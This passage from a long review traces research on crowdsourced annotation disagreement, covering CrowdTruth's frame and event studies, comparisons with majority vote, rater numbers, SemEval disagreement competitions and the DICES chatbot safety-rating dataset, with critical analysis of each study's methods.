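Another group found support for treating disagreement as information. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), Tong Shu Li, Benjamin Good and Andrew Su had a crowd annotate 60 sentences about drugs and diseases from an existing expert dataset. The crowd tended to agree more on sentences where the original experts had agreed more.

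### Words that fit several frames

FrameNet is a database in which linguists sort word senses into frames, each standing for a type of situation, event or thing. In its annotated texts, an expert normally assigns one frame to each word. In *Capturing Ambiguity in Crowdsourcing Frame Disambiguation* (2018), Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty asked 15 workers to tick every frame that fitted a highlighted word in each of 433 FrameNet sentences. The workers saw between 2 and 20 candidate frames, with definitions and examples.

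The researchers used a forerunner of version 2.0 with the same mutual weighting, and reported that in many applications the scores settled in fewer than eight rounds. At the best cutoff, the crowd's frames matched the experts' with an F1 above 0.67. This figure is hard to interpret because any frame that differs from the experts' choice counts as a mistake, even if it is sensible, and because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they calculated the score.

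In a sentence about a politician "becoming" the first US lawmaker to visit Iraq since the Gulf War, the frame BECOMING scored 0.995 and UNDERGO CHANGE 0.21. In a sentence about an island that "becomes" the center of Hong Kong life once a year, both frames scored 0.78. Some frames' average scores pointed to problems in FrameNet. KILLING averaged 0.95, but SUBJECTIVE INFLUENCE averaged only 0.37 because workers could hardly tell it from OBJECTIVE INFLUENCE.

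A frame can score highly and still be wrong. In a sentence about shops "aimed at the tourist market", the frame for aiming an instrument at a target scored 0.81, while PURPOSE, which both the expert and the researchers preferred, scored only 0.29. In another sentence, CRIMINAL INVESTIGATION scored 0.90 although nothing in it indicates that the investigation concerned a crime. In these cases the workers made the same mistake or the same assumption, so the scores did not reveal the error. Dumitrache and colleagues did show that the crowd matched the experts more often on sentences with high agreement, which makes the scores useful for deciding what to check first.

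In *A Crowdsourced Frame Disambiguation Corpus with Ambiguity*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2019) scaled this up to 5,042 word-sentence pairs from Wikipedia and used version 2.0. Fifteen workers judged each pair. This cost $1.35 per pair including platform fees, or about $6,800 in total. The corpus gives every candidate frame a score instead of naming one right answer. For 1,514 pairs, or 30 percent, no frame won a majority. For another 720, a majority of workers chose at least two frames.

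These figures do not mean that 30 percent of ordinary verbs are ambiguous, because the researchers selected verbs for a diverse range of candidate frames, and many of the frames overlap by design. In one sentence, a man "slices" at Hector's armor. The votes split among frames for dividing something into parts, causing harm, cutting, attacking and hitting a target, although what happened is easy to picture. Dumitrache and colleagues wrote that the sentences are not hard to understand and that each arguably has one best frame. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the set of labels.

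They also used the corpus to test Open-Sesame, a frame-labeling program from 2017 that normally outputs one frame. When the researchers changed its last step to score every frame, the average similarity between its scores and the crowd's rose from 0.57 to 0.69 on words that FrameNet covers. The program already had information about second-best readings, which the usual test did not measure.

On a measure that compares only the order of the frames, the modified program beat the crowd's top answer by 0.477 to 0.466. That comparison means less than it seems to, because a single-frame answer leaves all the other frames tied and cannot reproduce a ranking. On the similarity measure, the crowd's top answer scored 0.82, well ahead of the program. *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus* (2026) cites the 2018 frame study alongside newer frame models.

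### CrowdTruth against majority vote

In 2021, Dumitrache, Inel, Timmermans and four colleagues published the journal version of *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, which included the comparison with majority vote that the medical study lacked. They used version 1.1, which kept the cosine score and extended it to open-ended tasks.

In two closed tasks, workers picked medical relations and matched tweets to eight news events of 2014. In two open-ended tasks, they highlighted words in news sentences that refer to events and typed keywords for short sounds. The sounds came from a collection that Timmermans had annotated with Emiel van Miltenburg and Aroyo. The comparison did not cover Timmermans's work on question answering or controversy.

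| Task | Workers per item | Best cutoff | CrowdTruth F1 | Majority vote F1 | Expert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations, 975 sentences | 15 | 0.60 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| News events, 3,019 tweets | 7 | 0.40 | 0.955 | 0.932 | no experts |
| Event words, 200 news sentences | 15 | 0.05 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 |
| Keywords, 284 sounds | 10 | 0.10 | 0.843 | 0.45 or less | 0.45 or less |

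The large gains in the open-ended tasks come mostly from the cutoff. For each task, Dumitrache and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs and reported the one with the highest F1 on the reference labels. Majority vote used a fixed cutoff of half the workers, and took the most popular answer if none reached half.

The version 1.1 score ranks the annotations on a single item in the same order as a vote count, because it divides all the counts by the same number. In the paper's example, ten workers describe a sound. Five type "animal", three "dog barking" and two "walking", while "echo" and "loud" get one vote each. The scores run from 0.79 down to 0.15, so a cutoff of 0.10 keeps all five keywords, the same result as accepting every keyword that at least one worker typed. Majority vote keeps only "animal".

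The researchers removed suspected spammers before applying both methods, so spam removal does not explain the gap either. The experiment provides good evidence that requiring half the workers to agree is far too strict for open-ended tasks. To show that the CrowdTruth formula itself helps, the researchers would have had to compare it with a plain vote count that used an equally well-chosen cutoff.

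The reference labels are a second problem. Where the crowd and the experts disagreed, one author decided who was right. For the sounds, the researchers accepted every keyword from every worker they had not removed as a spammer, so keeping more keywords, even bad ones, could only raise a method's score. For example, they accepted both keywords when one worker heard a balloon popping and another heard a gunshot. Both may describe well what a listener hears, but at most one can name what made the sound.

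Dumitrache and colleagues checked for bias by scoring the methods against the expert labels alone. CrowdTruth still did better on news sentences and sounds. On medical relations, majority vote did essentially as well as CrowdTruth, so CrowdTruth's 0.06 lead in the table depends on how an author settled the disputed cases.

### Inel's work on events

Events are harder to annotate than names of people or places because annotators have to decide what counts as an event and how finely to divide it. A war, each of its battles and each shot are all events. Inel and Aroyo (2019) noted in *Validation Methodology for Expert-Annotated Datasets* that agreement still ranged only from 0.78 to 0.87, despite the many sets of guidelines experts had written for events.

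Inel and Aroyo examined two expert-annotated news datasets from TempEval-3, a 2013 competition for software that finds events and time expressions. Developers trained their systems on the first dataset, with 3,953 sentences, and tested them on the second, with 273. The researchers first looked for contradictions. The experts had marked "tenure" as an event in the training data and as a time expression in the test data. In the test data, they had marked "apology" as an event in one of its six occurrences. Overall, 74 of the 537 distinct event words in the test data were marked as events in some places and left unmarked in others.

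A search like this finds suspicious cases but cannot prove that they are errors. The noun "charge" was marked as an event in only one of five occurrences, but this may be correct, because a criminal charge is an event and a charge on a bill may not be. Inel and Aroyo therefore asked crowd workers to identify the events. Workers saw a sentence and a list of possible events drawn from the experts' annotations, the output of the competing systems and words that experts had marked elsewhere. They ticked the valid events, highlighted any missing from the list and explained their answer.

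The researchers tried eight versions of the task on 50 sentences, with 20 workers each. They concluded that asking workers for explanations makes them more reliable, but when the instructions were otherwise identical, asking raised F1 against the experts only from 0.89 to 0.90 for events and from 0.78 to 0.80 for time expressions. When they added more candidates and the option to highlight, F1 for events fell to 0.83. Inel and Aroyo attributed the fall to workers marking valid events that the experts had missed, but no third party judged these additions, and some may equally have been mistakes.

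The main run covered 4,202 sentences with 15 workers each and cost $3,112. The researchers scored the answers with version 2.0 and used them to retrain and retest ClearTK, a system from the 2013 competition. They reported that crowd labels improved its performance by at least 5.3 percent, but the results from the four combinations of training and test data suggest a different explanation for the improvement.

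| ClearTK's best F1 | Tested on expert labels | Tested on crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert labels | 0.788 | about 0.83 |
| Trained on crowd labels | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The improvement from 0.788 to 0.83 appears even when ClearTK is trained only on expert labels, so it comes from changing the test, and training on crowd labels adds nothing to it. Inel and Aroyo argued that the crowd labels events more consistently and that the expert test data is incomplete. Their examples of missed events support the second claim. But consistent labels are easier to predict, whether or not they are correct. The researchers also varied the cutoffs for the training and test data separately and picked the best result from the many combinations.

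The most useful part of this study is the search for contradictions, which costs almost nothing and needs no crowd. Inel and Aroyo had developed the approach in 2017 on names of people, places and organizations, where they also used a crowd to correct and extend expert annotations. Their experiments with task design followed a 2018 study that Inel led on topical relevance, or whether a document is about a given topic. *Crowdsourcing StoryLines* (Caselli and Inel, 2018) used CrowdTruth to select valid annotations of plot-like structures in news articles and compared them with expert data.

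### How many workers are enough

Annotation projects commonly use one to five people per item. In several of these studies, the researchers plotted F1 against the number of workers to see where it stopped rising.

| Task | F1 levels off at | Workers used | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| News events in tweets | about 5 | 7 | $0.14 |
| Medical relations | about 8 to 10 | 15 | $0.66 to $0.75 |
| Event words, joint study | about 10 | 15 | $0.30 |
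| Events, Inel and Aroyo | about 15 | 15 | $0.60 |
| Keywords for sounds | still rising at 10 | 10 | $0.10 |

Inel and Aroyo calculated their figure the most carefully, averaging 100 random draws of workers for each group size. The medical study added workers in the order they had answered, and few of its sentences had 15 or more workers. The figure for sounds is a weak measure of quality, since every additional keyword counted as correct.

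Majority voting also improved with more workers on the closed tasks, but it scored below CrowdTruth at every group size in the joint study. On the open-ended tasks, extra workers kept adding new answers, few of which could reach half the votes. The gain from extra workers therefore depends on both the task and the cutoff. For the medical sentences, stopping at eight workers would have saved about $340 of the $730 in pay, with little loss in F1.

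The scores of individual sentences can be unstable even when F1 for the whole dataset is stable, because errors on individual sentences average out. A reliable score for each sentence, which is CrowdTruth's main promise, therefore takes more workers than a stable F1. If 8 of 15 workers choose TREATS, the score with equal weights is 0.53, with a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 0.25. The same sentence could plausibly score 0.3 or 0.75 with a different 15 workers. Halving the margin would take 60 workers, which at the medical study's rate would cost $2.64 per sentence, more than the $2.00 for a medical student.

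## How the practice spread after the group dispersed, 2018 to 2026

The group's members taught CrowdTruth at conferences in 2018 and 2019, then went on to work in different places. In two projects from 2023, Aroyo and Inel still collected many answers per item and kept the disagreements, but no longer measured them with the CrowdTruth metrics. Meanwhile, other researchers organized competitions based on the idea of keeping disagreements, which some of them had reached earlier.

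### Meetings and new jobs

In July 2018, a conference on human computation in Zurich hosted the first workshop on Subjectivity, Ambiguity and Disagreement in Crowdsourcing. Aroyo, Dumitrache and Welty helped edit its proceedings. One speaker, Rhinehart, only partly accepted the group's position. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* (Rhinehart, 2018) discussed the argument that researchers should accept a large crowd's pooled judgments as "crowd truth", but proposed a range of acceptable annotations for each item. The range can have limits that do not depend on votes, so a popular answer could still be wrong.

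The Web Conference in San Francisco hosted a follow-up workshop in May 2019. Aroyo, Dumitrache, Inel, Timmermans, Welty and Zoltán Szlávik also gave a tutorial there, which lasted three and a half hours according to the conference program. Its abstract, *Crowdsourcing Inclusivity* (2019), presents CrowdTruth as a way to capture a wide range of "opinions and perspectives", whereas the first experiments were about what a medical sentence states, which is more a matter of fact than opinion.

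The group broke up around this time. The workshop proceedings, *Joint Proceedings SAD 2018 and CrowdBias 2018* (2018), still list Aroyo at VU. She had probably moved to Google by 2021, when she co-wrote a replication study whose data Google released. According to her Google Research profile, she now leads a team at Google DeepMind and has led safety evaluations of models such as Gemini. Inel worked at Delft University of Technology and then at the University of Zurich, and Timmermans went to IBM. Dumitrache also moved to industry. A website for SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, lists her at Talpa Network, a Dutch media company, and a paper from August 2021 lists her at the supermarket chain Albert Heijn.

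### Competitions on learning from disagreement

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared task, a competition in which organizers publish data and teams build systems for it. The organizers, who included Dumitrache, chose five datasets, none from CrowdTruth, in which several people had labeled each item.

For four of the datasets, the organizers trained two versions of the same model, one on the majority vote and the other on soft labels, which give each possible answer a probability based on the annotators' votes. The organizers then tested how well each version predicted the single correct answer.

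| Task | F1 with majority vote | F1 with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.753 | 0.767 |
| Whether a text has mentioned something before | 0.906 | 0.928 |
| Types of outdoor scene in photographs | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| Animals and vehicles in tiny images | 0.646 | 0.698 |

These results support the central claim of CrowdTruth better than most of the group's own experiments. Only the labels differed, and soft labels did better even on a test that allows only one answer per item. But the organizers did not use the CrowdTruth formulas to make the soft labels. In one task, for example, they took the probabilities from the statistical model MACE.

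More than 100 groups signed up for the first edition in 2021, but only one submitted results. Thirty teams took part in the second edition in 2023 and 15 in the third in 2025. No member of the CrowdTruth group co-wrote the papers on the later editions.

### How to score a distribution

The usual scores measure whether a system gives the right answer, so a different score is needed when the target is a distribution. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet that calls migration an invasion of soldiers. Two of six annotators labeled it hate speech, so the soft label is 0.33 for hate speech and 0.67 against. Suppose one system gives these probabilities and another gives 0.01 and 0.99. Both favor the majority's answer, so both get the same F1 score.

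The first two competitions used cross-entropy to tell such systems apart:

cross-entropy = −Σₖ p(k) × ln q(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of label k in the soft label, and q(k) is the probability the system gives it. Lower scores are better. The first system scores 0.64 and the overconfident one 1.54. A drawback is that a perfect prediction scores 0 only when the annotators are unanimous, so the average score depends partly on how much they disagree.

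In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues therefore switched to the Manhattan distance, Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|, which is 0 for the first system and 0.65 for the second. For ratings on a scale they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If four people rate a reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3 out of 6, a system certain of 1 has a distance of 0.75, and one certain of 6 has a distance of 4.25.

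All these scores are calculated as if the annotators' votes were the exact target, although a different handful of people would have voted differently. In the 2025 irony dataset, about five people labeled each item. If 70 percent of the population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted 0.7 would still have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from the votes of five random people. The best system in the competition scored 0.42 on irony, and sampling noise could account for much of that distance.

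### From unclear items to different groups

CrowdTruth began with ambiguous sentences, but the later competitions and Aroyo's work at Google also deal with differences between people. Suppose five of ten raters call a chatbot's reply unsafe. The reply may be so unclear that any rater could choose either label. Or it may be clear, but the five older raters object and the five younger ones do not. With equal weights, CrowdTruth gives "unsafe" a score of 0.5 in both cases. Researchers can't identify the groups from the worker scores either, because each person agrees with four of the nine others in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they need to know who the raters are or which of them regularly agree with each other.

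For one dataset in the 2023 competition, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labeled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups were completely opposed, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others did not. A majority vote cannot settle a three-to-three tie, so the organizers broke ties at random. Six people are too few to represent either population, but random error would not always run in one direction.

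Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings on a much larger scale in *DICES Dataset*. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller of the dataset's two collections, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation. The larger has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the US.

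As in CrowdTruth, Aroyo and colleagues collected far more answers than usual, published all of them, and did not treat experts as the final authority. The main change was recording each rater's age group, gender and race or ethnicity. To identify careless raters, they also looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, rather than using a score based on disagreement, and removed 19 of the 123. A careful rater with unusual opinions passes this check but could get a low worker score from CrowdTruth 2.0.

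Aroyo and colleagues found that agreement differed between racial and ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did after correction for chance. White raters agreed significantly more when agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The two measures can give different results because a group that rates nearly every conversation safe will have a large majority on each one, even if its few "unsafe" answers fall at random.

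The groups were also small and uneven. The researchers had aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race, but 49 of the 104 remaining raters were Generation Z, and 13 were multiracial, a category outside the original design. In a related study that Google Research summarizes, researchers used a statistical model to analyze 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations, and found that some demographic groups were more likely than others to report safety risks.

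Safety experts at Google had also labeled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34 percent of them. On 30 percent, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, even though a rater needed to answer yes to only one of the 16 questions for the rating to count as unsafe. If a third of the raters object to a reply, the majority vote is "safe", but a company may still not want its chatbot to say it. The full distribution shows how many people object, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. Aroyo and colleagues did not settle how to decide that, or how to separate sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed tasks.

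### Repeating the annotation

Researchers can check whether a disagreement is more than noise by collecting the answers again. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) analyzed nine datasets that researchers had collected three to five times, in one case about 20 years apart. They measured agreement within each round using Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for many raters and missing answers, and they also measured agreement between people from different rounds. If agreement between two rounds is as high as agreement within each, the two sets of raters are interchangeable, but if it is much lower, each set has its own consensus.

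In five of the datasets, 15 workers per video picked the concepts relevant to a news broadcast. Alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44, but people from different rounds agreed with each other about as much as people from the same round. The disagreement therefore came from the task and not from a careless set of workers, although many researchers would take such a low alpha as a sign of bad data. The share of workers who picked each concept also correlated at 0.85 or more between rounds. A high correlation is expected here because averaging cancels out individual differences. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one rating. For 15 raters and an r of 0.4, it gives 0.91.

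The results were different when four pools of raters, one each in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and one international, labeled the emotions on people's faces in videos. Alpha ranged from 0.13 in the international pool to 0.50 in Budapest, and the pools' labels correlated only weakly. Inel and colleagues attributed this to the raters' different backgrounds and recommended comparing separate pools of similar people. However, only two people per pool labeled each video. For two raters and an r of 0.25, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.40, so the correlation would have been weak even within one population. The direct comparison of agreement within and between pools is better evidence, and only a few emotions scored well on it.

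Inel and colleagues also estimated how many raters each task needs by drawing random groups of increasing size until the agreement score hardly varied between draws.

| Dataset | Items | Alpha | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News videos, all concepts | 969 | 0.40–0.44 | 6 |
| Similarity of word pairs | 353 | 0.50–0.59 | 12 or fewer |
| News videos, people | 234 | 0.39–0.41 | 11 |
| News videos, locations | 223 | 0.30–0.38 | 11 |
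| News videos, events | 208 | 0.37–0.44 | 12 |
| News videos, organizations | 59 | 0.25–0.30 | 14 |
| Product reviews | 20 | 0.20–0.41 | about 90 |
| Crisis tweets | 20 | 0.59–0.72 | 85–95 |

They took the high numbers as signs of subjective tasks, unclear categories or poorly chosen raters. But dataset size probably explains most of the difference, because an agreement score based on 20 items varies much more than one based on 969. The tweets and the reviews have only 20 items each, and they needed about the same number of raters even though the tweets have the highest agreement in the table and the reviews have some of the lowest.

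This method describes whole datasets and pools of raters, while CrowdTruth scores individual items. It also adds a test that CrowdTruth lacked, because a CrowdTruth score comes from one set of workers on one occasion. Inel and colleagues cite CrowdTruth 2.0 only as one of several techniques for combining answers.

### Mistakes, real variation and language models

Annotators can also make the same mistake every time a task is repeated, as they might with the sentence about streptococcus that twelve of fifteen workers misread in 2013. VariErr NLI, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, addresses this problem by including the annotators' reasons. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. An unusual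 answer with a good explanation is real variation, and one that the annotators reject on a second look is probably a mistake, a distinction that cannot be made from vote counts alone. However, the competition used only the first-round answers, so it rewarded systems for reproducing the annotators' mistakes as well as their real differences.

In the second part of the 2025 competition, systems predicted how each annotator would answer. The two best teams overall gave a language model examples of a person's earlier answers and had it predict the next one. On irony, the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always giving the most common answer. The winning team found that the earlier answers helped a lot and demographic information hardly at all, though another team improved a smaller model by adding nationality and ethnicity. If the winners' result holds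 more widely, the groups that DICES compares capture only a small part of how people differ. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

Researchers now use the ratings in DICES to test how well language models imitate human raters. *SimBench* (2025) uses 27,748 questions from the larger DICES collection, with an average of 72 human answers each, to measure how closely a model can reproduce the answers of people grouped by country, age, gender and education.

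### Influence and independent origins

The papers on all three competitions cite Aroyo and Welty's article on the seven myths and the group's frame corpus, but they also cite older sources of the same idea. Uma and colleagues mention work from 1994 on images of Venus and a 2005 paper by Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein, who studied how people decide what words such as pronouns refer to and proposed keeping every annotator's label instead of a single gold standard. In 2009, Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman used disagreement to find and exclude unclear items. Poesio helped organize all three competitions, so they could well have happened without CrowdTruth. The group's most direct contribution was Dumitrache's work on the first competition.

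The DICES paper cites the group's article on the seven myths but doesn't use the group's metrics to measure agreement. Fleisig and colleagues applied those metrics to DICES in 2025, but only to test how well the metrics detect spammers.
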